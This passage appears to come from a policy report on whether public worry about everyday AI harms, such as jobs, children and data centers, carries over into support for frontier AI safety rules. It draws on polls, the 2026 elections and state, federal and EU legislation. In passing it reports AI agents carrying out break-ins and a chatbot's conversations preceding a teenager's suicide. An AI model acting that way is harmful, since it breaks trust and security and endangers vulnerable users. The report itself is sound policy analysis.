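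The second round suggests that worry about everyday harm may not be enough to make people fear a catastrophe. At first, the script relied on warnings from the heads of AI companies, which conservatives didn't find convincing. Engagious replaced those warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, and participants took future dangers much more seriously. The firm had expected that starting with current problems would build credibility, and hadn't foreseen the need for a real example. Engagious also replaced one of the everyday harms in the script and acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the break-in may not explain the whole change.

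Lundgren and Tallberg's evidence is broader but less specific. People who saw AI as riskier, less predictable or more likely to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety over innovation. This preference was about as strong for AI at work as for AI in war, an encouraging sign that support for safety carries over from one use of AI to another. But while people preferred government authority to company self-regulation for AI in policing and war, they had no clear preference between the two for AI at work. If worry about jobs leads people to think of AI as a workplace matter, it may build less support for government power over AI developers.

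Other research measures risk too broadly to settle whether worry about everyday harms increases support for measures against catastrophic risk. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) cites studies in which support for regulation rises when people learn about specific risks, such as surveillance or discrimination by automated systems. These studies show that everyday harms can increase demand for regulation in general, but a law on hiring software might satisfy that demand. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to examine whether trust and perceived risk predict support for slowing AI down or banning some advanced systems, after adjusting for politics, education and exposure to AI. Researchers could use the same method to test whether everyday worries predict that support if they entered worries about jobs, children and loss of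 control as separate variables.

An experiment that ran in June 2026 may show whether worry about jobs carries over into support for measures against catastrophic risk. According to its registration, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* randomly assigned people to one of three video conditions, then measured what they expected from the labor market and whether they supported regulating AI. If a video increased both pessimism about work and support for testing powerful models, that would be the first good evidence of carry-over in individuals. If it raised support only for retraining or taxes on wealth, worry about jobs would seem to lead mainly to support for economic policy. Worry about children needs a similar experiment, with separate questions about age limits on chatbots and tests for dangerous abilities.

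## When worry becomes a political priority

AI became an election issue in the United States in 2026, but mostly through data centers and electricity bills. Few voters ranked AI itself among their top issues, and those who thought it would probably cause human extinction were hardly more likely to rank it there than other voters.

### Why politicians can ignore a large majority

Suppose 80% of a state's voters support a bill requiring safety testing for powerful AI models, and their senator votes against it. If 2% of those supporters care enough to switch to her opponent, she loses the votes of at most 1.6% of the electorate. An industry that dislikes the bill could threaten to run advertisements that would lose her more votes than that. If 10% of the supporters would switch, she could lose up to 8%, and the industry's threat would matter much less. Support for testing is 80% in both cases,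 but the issue is more salient to voters in the second.

Trippenbach and colleagues cite civil rights, climate change and gun rights as causes that campaigners put on the political agenda. They consider public mobilization necessary for strong AI rules. That may be an overstatement, because officials are also free to listen to safety researchers when AI is a low priority for voters. But Trippenbach and colleagues expected lobbyists to have more influence, given the cryptocurrency industry's political success and the Trump administration's support for faster AI development.

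### Fear of extinction and the top two issues

The Argument, a magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Jain reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

By subtraction, only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two issues. So roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Because of rounding, the 7% could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%. Even so, most people who expect AI to end humanity don't treat it as a leading political issue.

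The Argument's headline described these voters as people who "don't care," which is a little unfair. Someone can choose rent and medical bills as her two priorities and still care about extinction. She may also doubt that either party would do anything about it.

Jain thinks a danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. He compares AI to abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans. The same poll offers some support for this view, since voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which Jain and his colleagues consider most exposed to AI.

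Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results with Jain, worries that only a crisis will make AI a higher political priority, which would be too late if the crisis were a permanent loss of control.

### How much AI mattered in November

Polls from the fall put the importance of AI to voters anywhere between 1% and 56%. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports October surveys by AP-NORC and Gallup, and *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026) reports another by NBC News. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) gives a figure from NBC's exit poll. The 1% figure comes from a post-election survey by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm. Its founder described the survey at an event covered in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

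| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June | AI is one of my top two issues | 6% |
| Gallup, October 1–19 | data center construction is extremely important to my vote | 30% |
| AP-NORC, October 8–12 | AI is among the most important issues in my vote | 35% |
| NBC News, October | AI data centers are the country's most important issue | 3% |
| NBC News exit poll, November 3 | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in my vote | 56% |
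| Cygnal, after the election | AI drove my vote | 1% |

The high figures come from questions that let people call several issues important. In the AP-NORC survey, 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the war with Iran and 35% AI. These figures add up to 337%, so the average person named more than three of the five issues. When people have to choose one issue, very few choose AI. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, leaving about three in ten for all other issues.

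The 56% may also reflect views of data centers more than views of AI. Gage describes the exit poll question as covering AI and data centers, but Reason and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describe it as covering AI data centers. CBS News adds that data centers were not the most crucial issue.

Reason argues that the 3% understates the issue because voters object to data centers mainly over electricity prices, and many of them would have chosen the cost of living as their top issue. That seems right, but it makes the data center backlash look more like part of the anger about prices than a sign that voters now put AI first.

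None of the fall polls in the table repeated The Argument's question, so they can't show whether the Hugging Face break-in or the election campaign raised the salience of AI. They do suggest that the public would approve of a politician who regulated AI. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. But people who want a crackdown may not vote against a politician who fails to deliver one.

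### Why some advocates start with jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues hope to raise the salience of AI through worries that people already have. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk. They give three psychological reasons why messages about extinction fail:

- **Avoidance of death.** According to terror management theory, reminders of death cause anxiety, and people protect themselves by dismissing the message and holding more tightly to what they already believe.
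- **Exponential growth bias.** People underestimate anything that keeps doubling. A quantity that doubles every six months grows about 1,000-fold in five years. Someone who expects it to keep adding its original amount every six months would predict 11-fold growth, so an accurate forecast would sound absurd to her.
- **The self-reference effect.** People remember information better when they can connect it to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

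Avoidance of death is the least convincing of these. Trippenbach and colleagues' best example of a story that engages people is a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, which also reminds people of death. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until such stories appeared in late August 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues also credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with changing opinion and policy, and explain that many viewers could still remember the Second World War. That explanation fits the self-reference effect, but it also suggests that people will listen to a message about mass death if it seems real to them. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more dangerous, which is hard to explain if people shut such messages out.

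If lack of personal experience is the main obstacle to effective warnings about loss of control, those warnings should become more effective as people see AI systems misbehave. The psychological case against such warnings may therefore have been stronger in 2025 than it is now.

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. They ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a concern. But 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships, slightly more than the 57% concerned about jobs. Among parents, 69% worried about their child having a romantic relationship with an AI, and 52% about a friendship with one.

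Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that most people see AI as one of several forces making life more pressured and less stable. That view could bring many groups into a campaign, but they may not share safety researchers' priorities. Someone who sees AI as a symptom of an unfair economy might ask for higher taxes on the rich before she asks for tests of powerful models.

The foundation also sorted respondents into 20 groups by their answers to 15 questions about AI and the world, and looked for groups that were both worried about AI and politically active. One was the "Tech-Positive Urbanites," an estimated 20 million people across the five countries, who use AI a lot and fear for their jobs. Another was the "World Guardians," an estimated 31 million, who are more affluent, slightly older and socially progressive. Among the World Guardians, 57% were concerned about AI making decisions in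 war, compared with 49% about AI replacing human relationships. This group, one of the audiences that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend, may therefore be open to a message about large-scale danger.

Participants in the focus groups cared deeply about work, but they rarely connected the threat to their own jobs with political action and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A campaign with a frightening message about layoffs might lead them to take a course instead of writing to Congress.

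### How the foundation compared 18 messages

On October 20 and 21, 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

They used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person saw four randomly chosen messages on a screen, picked the most and least compelling, and then repeated the task with other sets of four, for a total of 15 screens. The number of times each message appeared is easy to work out:

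1,063 people × 15 screens × 4 messages = 63,780 showings

63,780 showings ÷ 18 messages ≈ 3,540 showings per message

Each person therefore saw each message about three times on average. That is a lot of data for a survey of this size, although three answers from one person provide less information than one answer from each of three people.

A simple way to score a message is:

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

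If people chose at random, they would pick each message as most compelling about 885 times and as least compelling about as often, for a score of zero. A message with 1,200 picks as most compelling and 600 as least compelling would score about 0.17. The average score across all the messages is also about zero, because people pick one most compelling and one least compelling message on every screen.

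The method prevents people from rating everything highly. It also works for people who could not rank 18 messages but can easily choose among four.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Those about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

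With only three messages per theme, one unpopular message can lower a theme's score considerably. A message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real did so badly that the average for mental health would have been about zero without it. Three better messages about extinction might have raised that theme's score too, though it was lower than the score for mental health.

The result for weapons deserves more attention than Trippenbach and colleagues give it, because the theme scored higher than existential risk even though it also concerns mass death. Their suggestion that global tensions raised the score is plausible, but many people may also find a catastrophe easier to take seriously when a human causes it. That would fit Quinnipiac's finding that more Americans fear misuse than autonomous agents. An advocate who wants tests for dangerous abilities could start with bioweapons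 rather than jobs or extinction.

### From a compelling message to a frontier rule

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. MaxDiff can't establish that, because it only ranks messages against one another. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 40 people in 100 to sign a petition, and one about extinction would persuade 38. If most people found the jobs message slightly more compelling, the extinction message would lose most direct comparisons despite being almost as effective. All 18 messages might also fail to persuade anyone to sign.

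The test recorded people's stated reactions, not their actions. Trippenbach and colleagues say they aimed to find the messages most likely to make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative, but they describe the task as choosing the most compelling message. A parent may find a message about chatbots and children very moving and still not contact a representative.

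The most serious gap in the evidence for carry-over is that the test didn't measure support for frontier rules. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that campaigners would have to deliberately link everyday harm to broader rules, and that a campaign could stall at parental controls or content warnings. The test therefore supports their advice on getting attention much better than it supports their hopes for what that attention would achieve.

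The Seismic Foundation has an interest in showing that its strategy works. But it also worries about AI's worst risks, so it has no obvious reason to want warnings about extinction to fail. This makes the low ranking of existential risk fairly credible for October 2025.

The test's result may be out of date, though, because the test took place before the AI incidents of 2026. Participants in Engagious's focus groups took future dangers more seriously after hearing about the Hugging Face break-in, but the groups were not a randomized test.

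Researchers could measure each message's absolute effect by randomly assigning each person one message, then inviting everyone to sign a real petition for independent safety testing.

### The case for direct warnings

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks listeners judge a danger partly by how seriously the speaker takes it, so he could object that a sentence on a screen has no speaker to judge. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI thinks the public lacks awareness of the danger, and could add that one sentence is too short to explain it. The hour-long event at Harvard was closer to what they have in mind, and it raised newcomers' estimates of the risk, but nobody measured whether AI became a higher political priority for them.

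Speaking directly about catastrophic risk also has a practical advantage. A campaign that recruits people through fear of layoffs will eventually have to discuss catastrophic risk to explain why it wants audits of dangerous abilities or the power to halt a model. Supporters who joined because of layoffs may then feel misled. The campaign could reduce this problem by mentioning both worries from the start.

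Time may also be short. Nick Penniman, the founder of the political reform group Issue One, said after the election that he understood "the idea of starting with kids" but that events would move very quickly. Mills reports that he wants comprehensive federal oversight, including an agency that can evaluate AI systems before release. Penniman was objecting to regulating one issue at a time and was not calling for talk of extinction. But if powerful systems arrive within a few years, a movement that needs a decade to get from regulating chatbots to regulating frontier systems will be too slow.

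The Argument's poll is a problem for this side. More than a quarter of voters think extinction from AI is likely, yet very few of them put AI in their top two issues, so persuading another quarter might change little. Soares could reply that agreeing with a pollster is different from having heard the full argument and a remedy that matches it. He may be right, but his claim needs testing as much as the claim that worry about jobs leads to support for frontier rules.

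### What campaign money achieved

Most of the AI money in the 2026 elections went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Gage reports that AI-focused committees spent $72.3 million. Of that, $27.9 million came from groups linked to the industry's campaign for light regulation, and $44.4 million came from groups that favor safety rules or oppose the industry's power. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) uses a different tracker and gives a total of $79 million across 68 seats. The $250 million in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) includes spending by the cryptocurrency industry.

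The largest industry network, Leading the Future, wants light rules and a single national law that overrides state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side, Public First wants stronger safeguards, and Anthropic gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm. Industry lobbyists did face opposition, though Trippenbach and colleagues had feared they would not, but much of the opposition's money came from Anthropic, itself an AI company, rather than from a public movement.

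The most expensive fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. The main target was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act on AI safety. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analyzed the campaign finance records for The Intercept. According to the summary of its results in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million in primaries, including $21.3 million (about 42%) to support or oppose Bores. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is a poor test of whether the issue wins votes. Bores thought the spending helped by raising the profile of AI.

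In November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered. According to Stan, it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Every candidate opposed by two groups hostile to the industry, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, lost.

A candidate's party evidently mattered far more than which side of the AI debate paid for the ads, so these results don't show a public verdict on AI. Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans, and nearly all the candidates those two groups opposed were Republicans. Public First is a useful comparison because it backed candidates from both parties for the same cause. The Democrats it supported won, and most of the Republicans lost.

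The advertisements show which worries campaigns thought would win votes. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats or their allies ran ads about AI or the accountability of technology companies. By its count, only two ads mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. The new ads most often linked technology companies and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington, though some warned about AI's dangers or promised to protect children.

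Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, argues that so many campaigns would not have paid for these ads without strong evidence from message tests. But operatives from both parties told the New York Post before the election that messages against data centers were performing poorly. Reason also cites an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. One explanation is that Republicans had turned against data centers too, so the issue no longer set the candidates apart. Another is that Democrats in harder races were more willing to try a new message.

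Some prominent winners made data centers a major theme. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, called his opponent "the face of data centers." PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) describes similar positions among the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Democrats did well almost everywhere that year, so nobody can tell how many votes the issue won them.

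### The 41 votes on data centers

Local ballot measures are better evidence because people voted on the issue itself. On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 measures about data centers, and the side opposed to development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or allowed construction. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. Mills's and Trapnell's reports both give one exception, but Reason counts two.

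The measures varied in strength. In Ohio, Granville and Piqua banned data centers outright, while Defiance and Sunbury banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. A Wisconsin community will require voter approval for any development that costs more than $450 million. Several of the Illinois measures were only advisory.

These communities are not representative of the country. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven, and a town is more likely to hold such a vote if many residents already object to a project. But CBS News found that large majorities of voters nationwide, including most Republicans, also opposed a data center in their own community.

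The reasons people gave were mostly local. Trapnell lists water and electricity use, noise, land use and the strain on the power grid. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasizes utility bills and pollution, and *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds local control and the speed of construction. Most of these everyday harms come from the buildings rather than the AI they run, so a factory that used as much power and water could provoke the same complaints.

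An earlier poll shows how much electricity bills matter. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) reports a Politico survey in which 37% supported a new data center in their area and 28% opposed one. Support fell to 23% if the center would add $5 to their monthly energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. Asked for their biggest concern, 29% of respondents chose higher electricity costs, 24% chose blackouts and 21% chose job losses. By late September, Quinnipiac found 72% opposed to a data center in their community and 21% in favor. The two pollsters' methods may differ, but opposition had probably grown a good deal.

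Some of the anger does seem to be about AI. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said at the event Mills covered that broader anxieties about AI influenced how people saw data centers, though he also thought the complaints about bills and water were reasonable. In Cygnal's focus groups, people called the buildings "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, heard voters say that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control.

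Those voters seem to have used "control" to mean a say in how their own lives and towns change, not the ability to stop an AI system. The local measures likewise concerned where companies may build, not how they must test their models. A company that can't build in Granville can still train the same model in another town.

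## What governments did with public worry

By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had passed rules for frontier AI, and the US Congress had not. Worry about children helped stop Congress from blocking the state laws, but it had little to do with writing them. The Trump administration has tried to offer child safety laws in exchange for a ban on other state AI laws. This is close to what the substitution claim predicts, although Congress hasn't accepted the trade.

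### The fight over state AI laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress added a 10-year ban on state regulation of AI to their budget bill. Such a ban is a form of preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. PBS reports that they later made the ban a condition of funding, so that only states that held back on regulating AI could get subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure. Governors of both parties objected.

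Republicans then tried to save the ban by cutting it to five years and exempting some popular laws, including those that protect children. Under that version, a state could have kept regulating children's chatbots but would have lost money for regulating frontier developers. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said the compromise "does nothing to protect kids or consumers," according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had negotiated the compromise with her fellow Republican Ted Cruz, abandoned it and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the ban entirely.

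The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, to remove the ban on state AI laws. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Republicans had been trying to save the ban until the evening before. Once Senator Blackburn changed sides, the ban was probably lost, and few senators had anything to gain by voting for it.

The winners talked about everyday harm in their statements. Blackburn mentioned her work with parents, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). Cantwell listed robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online, said senators had done "the right thing today for kids."

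But the ban would also have covered frontier rules, and California passed its own within three months. This is the best American evidence for carry-over, though the effect was indirect. Parents who worried about chatbots didn't ask for frontier rules, and many had probably never heard of them, but they helped protect the states' power to make such rules. The governors' wish to keep their own authority may have mattered just as much.

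A later attempt to attach preemption to the annual defense bill also failed, and on December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order instead. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), creates a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also withholds some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Finally, it directs officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, including those on frontier AI. The federal law would not override state laws on child safety or, for the most part, data centers, two of the everyday concerns that have mobilized the most people.

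The exemption limits only what officials may propose to Congress, so the task force can still sue a state over a chatbot law. Futurism argued that the order endangered many state protections for children.

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its proposals for national AI policy. *White House releases national AI policy framework* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, lists eight priorities, starting with protecting children online and ending with overriding burdensome state AI laws. None mentions catastrophic risk. By June, according to Stan (2026) in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, the administration had offered to support federal age verification, the Kids Online Safety Act, and a law against unauthorized digital copies of people in exchange for Congress blocking state AI laws.

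This is the closest any American case comes to substitution. The White House could offer child safety laws, which the public wanted, in return for overriding state AI laws, including their frontier rules. But that trade was not enacted in 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the main attempts to override state laws over the previous year were an order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

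The pressure may still have affected Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's law against discrimination by AI systems, an everyday harm that had no exemption. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based mainly on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. Colorado had already delayed the original law once, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

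### California passed both kinds of law

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to be able to shut them down and to hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in the same month that he signed bills against deepfakes. Large AI companies, investors and several of the state's Democrats in Congress had lobbied against SB 1047. Their opposition is enough to explain the veto, even though the timing looks like substitution, with the deepfake laws satisfying the public's demand for action.

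Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, published in June 2025, favored making companies disclose how they manage severe risks. SB 53, written by the same state senator as SB 1047, largely followed that approach, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. The largest developers must publish their plans for assessing catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish whistleblowers. The law counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, and it explicitly includes harm from a model that evades its developer's control. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while several technology trade groups opposed it.

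Two weeks later, Newsom signed SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots. Its supporters included the mother of a boy who had killed himself after long conversations with one. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, keep sexual content away from minors and regularly remind them that they are talking to a machine. The law applies to small companies as well as to OpenAI and doesn't cover catastrophic risk.

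The legislature passed both laws in the same session, which is evidence against the simplest version of substitution. It is much weaker evidence for carry-over, because SB 53 drew on the experts' report and its supporters argued for it mainly on the grounds of severe risk. To show that public worry about children helped SB 53 pass, a researcher would have to find legislators who voted for it because of that worry, and nobody seems to have looked for them.

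A smaller substitution did take place among the laws on children. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from minors. Some child safety groups had already withdrawn their support for SB 243 because amendments had weakened it. This episode fits Leicht's warning that politicians will choose the easiest measure to pass, although both bills dealt with everyday harm.

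SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher who works on severe AI risks, approves of its light touch but points out in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) that a company can comply by publishing a document that covers every required heading and reveals very little. His example is xAI, which describes its precautions only in general terms even though Musk often warns about superintelligence.

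### New York's RAISE Act

A law passed with New York's state budget in May 2025 requires operators of companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users that they aren't talking to a person. A month later, the legislature passed the RAISE Act, a bill on frontier AI models, by 58 votes to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. Those majorities suggest that legislators still wanted to regulate AI after passing the chatbot law.

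The sponsors argued for the act mainly by citing catastrophic risks, such as the danger that AI could help someone make a bioweapon. Technology companies and investors lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, little more than a week after the president's order, but only once legislators had agreed to amendments that brought much of it into line with SB 53. The amendments lowered the maximum fines and removed a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act still covers catastrophic risk, including loss of control.

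The New York law gives the state's financial regulator some power to write detailed rules, which could make the law's transparency requirements stricter than California's. But Bullock doubts that a state financial agency can supervise software companies on the other side of the country as closely as the federal government could.

Illinois followed in 2026 with a law that adds independent audits. New York's chatbot law didn't prevent its frontier law, which is evidence against substitution. But the sponsors didn't rely on worry about chatbots to pass the frontier law, so the case offers little support for carry-over.

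### Congress and the White House in 2026

#### Bills on children and chatbots

On April 30, 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act by 22 votes to none. The bill would ban AI companions for minors and make it a crime for a company's chatbot to encourage a child to self-harm (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Parents whose children had died or hurt themselves watched the vote. Hawley, the sponsor, told Fox News that the industry had lobbied hard against the bill at the last minute (*Hawley champions GUARD Act*). Civil liberties groups object that the bill's language is too broad (The Record, *Senate Judiciary advances bill*).

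The House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, on June 29 by 267 votes to 117, 11 more than the required two-thirds of those voting. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) says the package covers threats, sexual exploitation and drug sales on online platforms, and adds parental controls for AI chatbots. Blackburn and Cantwell opposed it because it doesn't give platforms a legal duty to prevent harm to children. In August, a Senate committee advanced four proposals, including measures on chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* predicted that these proposals would clash with the House package.

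These bills fit carry-over and substitution equally well. A believer in carry-over can point out that legislators of both parties are getting used to placing duties on AI companies over the industry's objections. A believer in substitution can reply that the AI bills that get through committees and floor votes deal with children, and that none of them would require developers to test models for dangerous abilities. The predictions of the two claims differ only on what Congress will do after a children's bill becomes law.

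The KIDS Act also sets only a federal minimum, so states can pass stricter laws to protect children. The House's leading negotiators added this provision in a late compromise. It does nothing for frontier AI rules, but supporters of those rules could use it as a model.

#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, eventually copied it. Their first draft, in June 2026, combined federal frontier rules with a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Child safety advocates were among its opponents because they feared the block would reach laws on children. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that the bill traded away child safety and civil rights laws "for nothing in return" (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Bullock thought most of these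 critics would support the bill or stay neutral if it replaced only state frontier laws.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced by the two on July 23, is close to what he asked for. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it leaves in place state laws that protect minors and is meant to replace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. In exchange, the largest developers would have to pay for continuous outside assessment, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An emergency order could last 45 days, or 90 after a full finding, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. The bill's threshold for a catastrophe is nearly the same as SB 53's and far below the Delphi panel's, so the bill covers many disasters that the panel would have ranked below catastrophe.

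On November 19, Trahan published a revised outline that would also preserve more protective state frontier laws. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, wants a single national rulebook. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, almost all of it from extra tax revenue as businesses adopt AI faster. Broadband Breakfast notes in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) that this figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

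Child safety groups probably helped narrow the bill's preemption, which would count as carry-over if the bill passes. But it was still in committee in the fall, and its sponsors will have to start again unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January.

#### The Mythos scare and the White House accord

Voters had little to do with the most forceful federal action of the year. In April, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos with unprecedented hacking abilities. According to Bullock, officials who had spent months dismissing such risks then set up a voluntary program for testing models before release. On June 12, they used export controls to stop foreigners from using a related model, Fable 5, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from the public. Trahan also cited Mythos as her reason for backing a federal bill.

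*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the month before the September 29 accord, a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about existential risk, the company's chief executive called for slower development, and AI companies disclosed more break-ins by their agents. Trump had called such warnings a "hoax" earlier that month, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Under the accord, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed voluntary commitments with the president on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

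The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
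| January 31, 2027 | have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the commitments remain voluntary. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole in the lack of checks on auditors. She runs a company that sells this kind of assessment, so she would benefit from stricter standards. But Bullock, who doesn't sell audits, makes a similar point about the Illinois law. He argues that when AI companies pay their own auditors, the auditors compete to cause them the least trouble.

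Public worry may have played some part in the accord. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke at the White House about building public confidence, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. But the worry was at least partly about dangerous AI systems, so this isn't a clear case of everyday worries influencing policy.

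The accord also doesn't fit the usual definition of substitution, because it deals with frontier safety. But a weak promise on the right subject could take the pressure off Congress as effectively as a strong law on chatbots. The new Congress will test that. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and their incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the result could bring a federal standard but doesn't expect it to end the patchwork of state laws.

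### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, when few people outside the field were thinking about catastrophic risk from AI. The proposal dealt with everyday harm, including biased hiring software, unfair credit decisions and police use of face recognition. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models.

ChatGPT appeared while the Council and the Parliament were still working on the text. Members of the Parliament wanted duties for the developers of models like the one behind it, while France, Germany and Italy argued in late 2023 that developers should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The final act gives extra duties to developers of models that pose "systemic risk," and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. These developers must test their models, reduce serious risks, report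 serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Parliament approved the act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

The duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission can fine developers from August 2026. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks. Meta refused to sign the code.

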